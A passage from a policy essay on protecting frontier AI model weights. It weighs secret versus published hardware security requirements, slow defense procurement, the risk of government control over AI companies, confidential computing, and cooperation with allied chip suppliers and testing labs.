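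The government could keep its own designs secret but publish requirements, attack budgets and pass-or-fail results. Companies would develop their own enclosures and pay to test them in a government testbed. OpenTitan shows that a security chip can withstand having its design made public, which has also made its bugs easier to find. Commercial accelerators have buyers in every major country, so engineers should assume that a state will learn the design anyway.

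### Slow procurement

The Pentagon published the first version of CMMC in January 2020 and finished the rules in the autumn of 2025. If the AI framework took as long, contractors would be subject to it around 2031. That is later than the deadline that would require a developer to start work on its chips now.

This objection is strong against relying on purchasing rules but weaker against funding research. DARPA and other defense agencies can sign agreements called other transactions, which avoid many of the normal contracting rules. A chip maker can also start work before a regulation is finished, though it needs a stable list of requirements before the architecture stage ends. An agency could supply that list in a few months by adopting the hardware parts of the SL5 draft.

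### State control over AI companies

A company that moves its best model into a government building gives the government power over it. The government would decide who may enter, and it could shut the company out or demand uses of the model that the company opposes. Nevo's quarterly exercises would also teach the intelligence agencies how to break into each developer's systems. DiMolfetta (2026) reports in *Trump memo pushes national-security agencies to move faster on AI* that the president has already told the FBI and the Director of National Intelligence's office to build "deep, proactive" relationships with these companies.

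Confidential computing could reduce this risk if the company ran the key service itself. The government could still turn off the power, but it couldn't read the weights or alter the model unnoticed. With current chips this protection would be weak, because the government could mount physical attacks like those of 2025. Until the hardware resists such attacks, a company in a government building would have to depend on its contract and the courts.

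The research, testbeds and small pilots in Nevo's early steps leave the companies in charge of their models, so they don't require a decision about who should control a very powerful model. Some people would see government control as an advantage because they trust elected officials more than company executives with such a model. That view is reasonable, but a security program is a poor way to decide who should have control.

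### Leaving out allies

A purely American program would also depend on foreign suppliers. TSMC makes NVIDIA's chips in Taiwan, and two South Korean companies, SK Hynix and Samsung, make most of the world's HBM. Engineers who want to put encryption in the bottom die of a memory stack may have to share the security requirements with a Korean manufacturer. Much of the expertise is abroad too, including at Cambridge, where researchers work on CHERI, and at the German laboratory that tested OpenTitan.

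Allies could divide the work while keeping some secrets from one another. More than 30 countries already recognize one another's Common Criteria certificates, though generally only at the lower levels, because governments don't rely on foreign laboratories for their most sensitive equipment. A smaller group of allies might accept the results of one another's attack tests on accelerators. Rosen and Covino recommend closer work between CAISI and the UK's AI Security Institute, including joint evaluations of models, and the two could also evaluate hardware together.

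Including its allies is in the United States' own interest. American companies are placing models in foreign data centers, and an attacker needs to steal only one copy of the weights. If only a few American data centers have the best chips and enclosures, a state that wants the weights will try to steal them from countries that weren't allowed to buy that protection.
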